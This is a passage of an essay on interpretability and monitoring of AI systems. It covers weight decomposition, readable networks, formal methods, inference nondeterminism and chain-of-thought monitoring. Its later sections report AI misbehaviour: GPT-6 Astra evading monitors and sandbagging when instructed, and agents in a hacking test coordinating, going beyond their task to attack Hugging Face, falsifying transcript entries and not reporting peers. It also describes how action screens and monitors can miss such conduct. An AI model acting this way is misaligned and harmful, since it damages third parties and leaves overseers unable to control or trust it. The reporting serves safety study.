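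Unlike the previous version, this one searches for damaging masks. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a lenient test would mark both as unimportant. This test marks both as important, because removing only one changes the output by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the method to decompose 28 million of the 67 million weights in a four-layer model, leaving out the tables that turn words into numbers and back. The result had about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model used 205 of them, or about 2%, on a typical word. Many pieces had recognizable jobs. One responds to "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". The method also worked on the layers that control attention, which transcoders don't explain. Bushnaq and colleagues then used the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emoticons.

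The decomposition is still rough. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The pieces withstood a search of about 20 steps for damaging masks, but a search of 160 steps ruined the predictions. They argue that a good decomposition need not survive every attack of this kind, so it is unclear how much the failure at 160 steps matters.

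The decomposition is also not much shorter than the weights. Each piece consists of two lists with between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers in total, so 10,000 pieces use between 15 and 38 million numbers to describe 28 million weights. It is useful because a person can study the pieces separately, and only 2% of them matter for any one word.

In a LessWrong post announcing the paper, the researchers say that their approach is more or less ready for models people care about. They have yet to show this for the largest language models, which have hundreds of billions of weights, roughly ten thousand times as many as they decomposed. A reader commented that the method looks for pieces that matter only occasionally, but the circuits most worth finding, such as those that help a model deceive people, might be in use almost all the time. One of the researchers replied that the method had found two pieces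 that work on nearly every word and together let the model look back at the previous word. But he granted that it would have trouble separating several circuits that are all in use on every word of every prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues had already found a hidden aim that was always active. The model they studied had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Features representing those flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when the flaws were irrelevant.

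### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then chose simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't require. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to follow from end to end.

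Unlike the Breakout networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote, these networks learned from data, so a network doesn't need an author to contain readable circuits.

A network with more of its weights set to zero is easier to read but less capable at the same size. Larger networks improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. A readable network also doesn't explain an ordinary one already in use unless researchers can show that the two work in the same way, and Gao and colleagues had only early results on that.

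### Addition on a dial

In a well-known 2023 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered a complete algorithm from an ordinary trained network, a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock returns to 1 after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had learned to use trigonometry, whereas people would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary.

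On a dial with 113 evenly spaced positions, each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7. Their sum is 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7. Adding angles therefore includes the return to 0 automatically.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. It can then use a formula from school mathematics,

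cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

and a similar one for the sine. To choose an answer, it gives every candidate c a score equal to the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of c. The right answer scores 1, since the difference is zero.

On this dial, though, the neighbors of the right answer score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several dials, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. On a dial where consecutive numbers are 40 steps apart, the neighbors score −0.61. With just these two dials, the right answer would score 2 in total and its neighbors about 0.39.

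Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Its performance was destroyed when they removed the few dials it uses, but was unharmed when they removed everything that belonged to other dials. The algorithm also helped explain how the network had learned. During training, the network first memorized the examples it had seen and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. The trigonometric mechanism had been growing gradually before this improvement, although the improvement looked sudden.

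People recovered a short program from this network's unlabeled weights, so training doesn't by itself make a small network unreadable. However, this task has a short rule. One line can generate the whole table of 12,769 sums modulo 113, but no comparable line generates the facts about balloons.

Even when the task is a short rule, knowing the task and the training code isn't enough to be sure which algorithm a network will learn. Lindsey and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found some transformers that do modular addition by a different method. For ordinary addition in large language models, one group of researchers has found something like the dials, and another has found a collection of rules of thumb. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are compatible with both findings.

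### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers often disagree about whether somebody understands a network. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed a less subjective test. Somebody who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well, and the better they understand it, the shorter the proof can be.

They tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right, and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. One could check from the weights, in a few thousand comparisons, that each value attracts more attention than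 every smaller one, and then calculate how much the rest of the network could interfere. This guarantees a minimum accuracy across all inputs, not just a sample.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and applied them to 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. When the account of the mechanism was more faithful, the guaranteed accuracy was closer to the true accuracy.

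Their main obstacle was the part of the weights that no mechanism explained. It looked like noise and did little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst that each unexplained part could do. These allowances add up even if the worst cases could never happen together. The lock in the shared-counter program left nothing unexplained, so a few lines of proof were enough for any number of copies. In a language model with many layers, the allowances might soon grow so large that the guarantee would be useless.

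This test exposes explanations that only sound good. If an explanation of a network doesn't lead to a proof shorter than trying every input, either the explanation has left out something important or the rest of the network is too irregular to ignore.

### How far can this go?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They thought a model that takes up terabytes was unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and said that years of effort had produced few practical results. They recommended that researchers work from the top down, finding activations that correspond to broad traits, such as honesty, and learning to monitor and control those without explaining every neuron.

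Their point about size is Lillicrap and Kording's argument applied to language models. It counts against a short explanation of everything, which Olah never expected. Engineers understand operating systems too large for any one person to hold in mind, because they can study one part at a time and look up the rest. So the disagreement is about whether trained networks divide into parts that can be understood separately. The evidence so far is mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues found thousands of such parts in a small model, but the parts reproduce its behavior only roughly. Claude 3.5 Haiku often uses several routes to one answer, some of them fairly independent. Lindsey and colleagues found no satisfying explanation for three quarters of the prompts they tried.

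In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than much simpler classifiers at recognizing harmful requests from a model's activations. In December, it gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now prefers to start from a practical problem, try the simplest method first, and measure whether it helps. Nanda, who leads the team, helped recover the addition algorithm but no longer thinks that attempting the same for language models is the best use of researchers' time.

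Those who still hope for full reverse engineering, including Gao, can answer that simple methods also have limits. A classifier trained on known kinds of harmful request may fail on a new kind. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that researchers need to know how the weights work to change a model precisely or predict its behavior on inputs unlike those they have studied. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a method that might work in ten years would do little to help a company decide this month whether to release a model.

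For now, the pragmatists have the stronger case on safety. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed the part that mattered. The methods can still be valuable when they do find something, as they did with the planned rhymes and the always-active hidden aim.

Byrnes raises two further objections, the first of which is about scale. An AI that learned as people do would build up an enormous, unlabeled model of the world. Even if researchers could explain any item they chose, they couldn't read them all. Other AI systems could do the reading, and Ameisen and colleagues remark that it may one day be enough for features to make sense to an AI. But people would then have to trust those systems, and Astra never found the keyword in the poisoned models it audited.

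Byrnes's second objection is that such an AI would keep learning while people used it. A description of its weights would start to go out of date as soon as researchers finished it, and the AI might form concepts that no person has ever had. This matters less for the language models studied so far, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. For a system that never stops learning, researchers would have to keep repeating the work or find invariants, which are statements that remain true whatever the system learns. To find them, researchers would have to study the learning rule as well as the weights.

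## Many copies running at once

Engineers who run a large online service can usually read all of its code, which has the variable names and comments that a trained network lacks. They still put a lot of effort into watching it run, because much of a running program's state comes from outside its code. An online shop's code doesn't specify how many customers will arrive on Monday morning, when a disk will fail, or in what order messages from two cities will reach the same computer. It doesn't contain the shop's stored data either. A program that prints address labels may work for years, then fail on a customer record with no street name.

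### Checking a design

Suppose a shop's computer asks a bank's computer to charge a customer $20. The bank's computer makes the charge, but its reply gets lost. The shop's computer gets no answer, treats the request as failed and sends it again, so the customer pays twice. An engineer might number the requests and have the bank's computer ignore any request whose number it has already recorded. But if the bank's computer crashes after making the charge and before recording the number, the customer can still pay twice. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the crash would have to happen between those two steps.

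A model checker is software that searches for such cases. Engineers write a short, precise description of the design, including lost messages and crashes, and add an invariant such as "no customer pays twice for one order". The checker works through every state a small version of the system can reach, perhaps with two customers and one crash. If the invariant fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure. A person could prove in a few lines that the lock protects the shared counter, but many designs have too many cases to check by hand.

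*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that engineers in Amazon's cloud-computing business had used formal methods since 2011. The services look simple to customers, but they run on complex networks of computers that must stay available when parts fail. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) describes TLA+, Lamport's language for writing formal descriptions of systems, as central to the approach.

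Amazon's engineers found that testing code was inadequate for finding subtle errors in a design, according to a passage quoted in slides from Amazon Web Services (2023). Code can carry out a faulty design perfectly. In 2015 the engineers published a version of their paper as *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. *Industrial Use of TLA+* lists as one of its main conclusions that these methods find design bugs that no other technique known to the engineers can find. This is the judgment of people who chose the method, not the result of a controlled comparison. But Amazon kept using it, and by 2023 the company's code included more than 100 TLA+ models, according to the slides.

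A model checker examines only the description, so programmers can still make mistakes when they turn a correct design into code. The description may also leave out something that matters. *Industrial Use of TLA+* gives an example from Intel. Engineers had formally checked some areas of a processor early, and only one error in the processor's internal organization turned up in those areas in finished chips. They missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected circuitry would never interact with certain other mechanisms.

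In *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, Amazon's engineers write that they tolerate very short periods of slow responses but treat long, severe slowdowns as errors. They knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that software could predict these slowdowns.

In a made-up example of such a slowdown, a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 90. It pauses for a few seconds and a queue builds up. The customers' computers wait for one second, give up and send their requests again. If they all do this, the server receives 180 requests a second and spends much of its time answering computers that have stopped waiting. The queue keeps growing long after the pause has ended. An engineer who read only the program on one customer's computer would see nothing wrong with it, because giving up and trying again after a second is a sensible rule for a single computer.

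### Following one request

Engineers use distributed tracing to find out how much time each part of a running system takes. The software gives each request an identifier. Every computer that works on the request passes the identifier on and records when it started and finished. Another program then collects these records and puts them in order.

If a page takes two seconds to load, the trace might show 40 milliseconds spent checking the customer's password, 60 looking up prices, and 1,900 waiting for a service that recommends other products. The engineer then knows which service to examine. Like Dijkstra's pointers and loop counts, the identifier locates each event within the progress of one piece of work, even when that work is spread over many machines.

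Tracing captures the real load and the real data, which the designers may have left out of their model. But a million traces without a double charge don't prove that one is impossible. A model checker can rule it out for the small version of the system, so engineers need both. Storing every trace is expensive, so companies often keep only a sample, which may miss a rare failure.

### One model, many contexts

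When a company runs many instances of a language model at once, they share the same weights but have different contexts. Some instances are agents, which work through tasks by themselves using software tools. An agent may also have memory files, where it saves notes to read later. Two agents can get different results from the same tool, for example if a web page changes between their visits. Some agents also receive messages from other agents.

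Suppose two agents are working on the same program, and one has read a note from last week saying the tests are unreliable. When a test fails, that agent may ignore it, while the other spends an hour looking for the cause. Nobody could tell from the weights which agent would ignore the failure. The note works like the one Turing imagined a person leaving so that the work could continue later.

Nobody can list the possible contexts and check them all. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, a context of only 16 tokens has 10^80 possibilities, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input. With the same vocabulary, a context of that length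 has 10^5,000,000 possibilities.

Most possible contexts are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves far too many to test. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, a page of 500 tokens would still have 10^500 versions. A company that tested a billion contexts a day would test fewer than 10^14 in a century.

As with the lock, a short proof can cover a huge number of states. Engineers can prove some things about the ordinary software around a model, such as that the software never makes a payment without a person's approval. But nobody has an invariant that covers what a large language model will write in every context.

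### One question and 80 answers

The weights and the full context may not determine what an instance will write. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting a number called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers in practice.

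In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

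Thinking Machines showed that the order varies mainly because servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the software may divide up its sums differently for large and small batches. This affects the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment, though not on what they write. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because the chip's many processors finish their work at slightly different times, but current software for running language models avoids that kind of variation.

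To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". A tiny difference in rounding changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied, but the model then generates the rest of the response from a different context.

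Thinking Machines also wrote software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this software, all 1,000 answers were identical. But it was slower in a test with a smaller model, where the best version took 42 seconds and the ordinary software took 26.

Engineers can remove this unpredictability if they accept slower performance, so it isn't inherent to language models. Without the fix, an engineer who wants to reproduce an agent's strange action would also need to know how busy the server was at the time. That depends on other people's requests, which aren't recorded in the model's weights or the agent's context.

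### Written reasoning as a partial trace

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text stays in the context, so it influences what the model does next. It is part of the trace of the run and, unlike the activations, is in ordinary language. But a model can compute something without writing it down, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it calculated 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting.

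A reader may also be unable to tell which written steps mattered. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues studied this in *Thought Anchors* (2025), using a model that solves mathematics problems. They chose ten hard questions that the model gets right between 25% and 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

The simplest test is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. On this test, sentences that carry out calculations seem to matter most. But a calculation may follow almost automatically from an earlier decision. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue 100 times from the point just before a sentence, and 100 times from just after it. They kept the continuations in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

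importance of a sentence = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the sentence is replaced, q(a) is the share when it is kept, and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and the right one appears in 80% of runs when the sentence is kept but 30% when it is replaced. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be zero.

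On this measure, the most important sentences are usually those in which the model makes a plan, expresses doubt or goes back on an earlier step. In one example, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first plans to multiply the five digits by four, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The multiplication is correct but the plan is wrong, so the sentence that matters is one that leads the model to reconsider the plan.

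Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's internals using two methods. One measures the attention from later sentences to a given sentence, and the other blocks that attention and records what changes. The results of both correlated only weakly with those of the reruns, at about 0.2. The researchers consider this substantial for noisy measurements of somewhat different things, but correlations this low mean the methods can often disagree about a particular sentence. The main results come from one fairly small model working on mathematics.

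A model's written reasoning helps people monitor it only if the reasoning includes the relevant information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more technical report, which calls the decrease "substantial".

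OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, but if the flagging system relied partly on the written reasoning, some of this improvement could be due to Astra writing less that would incriminate it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

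Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so more of the work can happen between one token and the next. The experts Fortune spoke to worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

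### The agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately, but they downloaded software from the same internal server, and some noticed signs of one another there. On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

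*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. By then, some 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

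The instances of the research model presumably had the same weights, but they took on very different jobs. About ten hours after one agent posted the first message, a second arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the second a file of findings, and the second went on to organize the work of hundreds of others. Some agents specialized in one part of a project. Others, with little budget left, volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. If the weights were the same, these differences must have come from the agents' tasks, budgets, histories and messages, and from chance.

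The messages became part of the agents' memory. Sometimes the system reset an agent to an earlier state, which erased its recent history but not its posts on the board. Agents appear to have begun saving notes there so they could recover them after a reset. A complete copy of one agent's context would therefore have left out information the agent relied on.

A false belief also spread this way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed the test. They thought they couldn't use these answers, because a paper about the test led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't included that check, but much of the agents' later work was an attempt to get around it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly a search for information about how the scoring worked.

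METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused entirely and between three and six that considered telling a person about other agents' misconduct, but none that did.

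METR learned all this from logs. Two of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol read them. The instances made mistakes that a careful person would have avoided. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the same model had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the instances had misled the investigators.

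The logs were incomplete too. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents were much less inclined to alter their written reasoning, which made it a better source than the record of their actions. Investigators may not be able to rely on written reasoning if later models can control theirs as Astra can.

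### What the weights could have shown

Someone who could read the research model's weights perfectly might have learned that it looks for ways around an impossible task, helps other agents to its own detriment and seldom reports them. But they would have had to look at the test and the software around it to learn that so many tasks were impossible, that the agents shared a server, and that OpenAI had left out the check the agents feared. No one could have worked out from the weights which agent would post the first message, either. Tens of thousands of agents started, and only about 1,200 joined the conversation.

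Some evidence suggests that the agents' tendency to communicate was in the weights and didn't depend on particular messages. Agents had been leaving messages on the same kind of server in June. On July 6, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which it says erased all the messages. New agents began on July 7, and by the next day some were leaving messages. The agent that started the main board didn't know about an earlier board. So the agents didn't need old messages to start communicating, but their tasks and software were also much the same as before and may have mattered as much as the weights.

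Current methods for reading weights couldn't have reliably shown this tendency. It would have been more practical to look for it by running copies of the model in a staged version of the test, with a shared server and some impossible tasks, if anyone had thought to try. The case surprised even people who study such risks. One of the investigators titled a personal essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

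After the attack, the investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. So they couldn't replace one message or one line of reasoning, as Bogdan and colleagues did, to see whether the agent would still have joined. They could only report the reasons agents wrote down. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned wanting access to the scoring system or information about it. Nobody knows how many of those 97 would have joined without that reason.

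Part of the problem was visible in the design of the surrounding software, rather than in the weights or the logs. OpenAI needed an invariant such as "no agent can read anything that another agent has written". As METR understands it, the software on the shared server wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. An engineer could have discovered this before any agent ran by listing everything the agents shared. Like the engineers at Intel, OpenAI had relied on the parts of its system not interacting. Checking the design would have shown that the agents could communicate, but not that they would attack another company.

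METR also can't tell from the logs why a large share of the agents, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. It suspects that something outside the agents shut them down.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether such behavior can be traced to particular training runs. Investigators would need the training records to do this, as well as the final weights and the incident logs.

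Other companies run far more agents than the 1,200 in this case. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

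A screen that checks each action separately can miss problems that arise only when actions combine, just as each copy of the counter program follows its instructions correctly but the total is still wrong. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes a second system that reviews what agents have already done and is meant to catch problems that develop gradually across several of them. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and software selects about 50 of those to pass to people.
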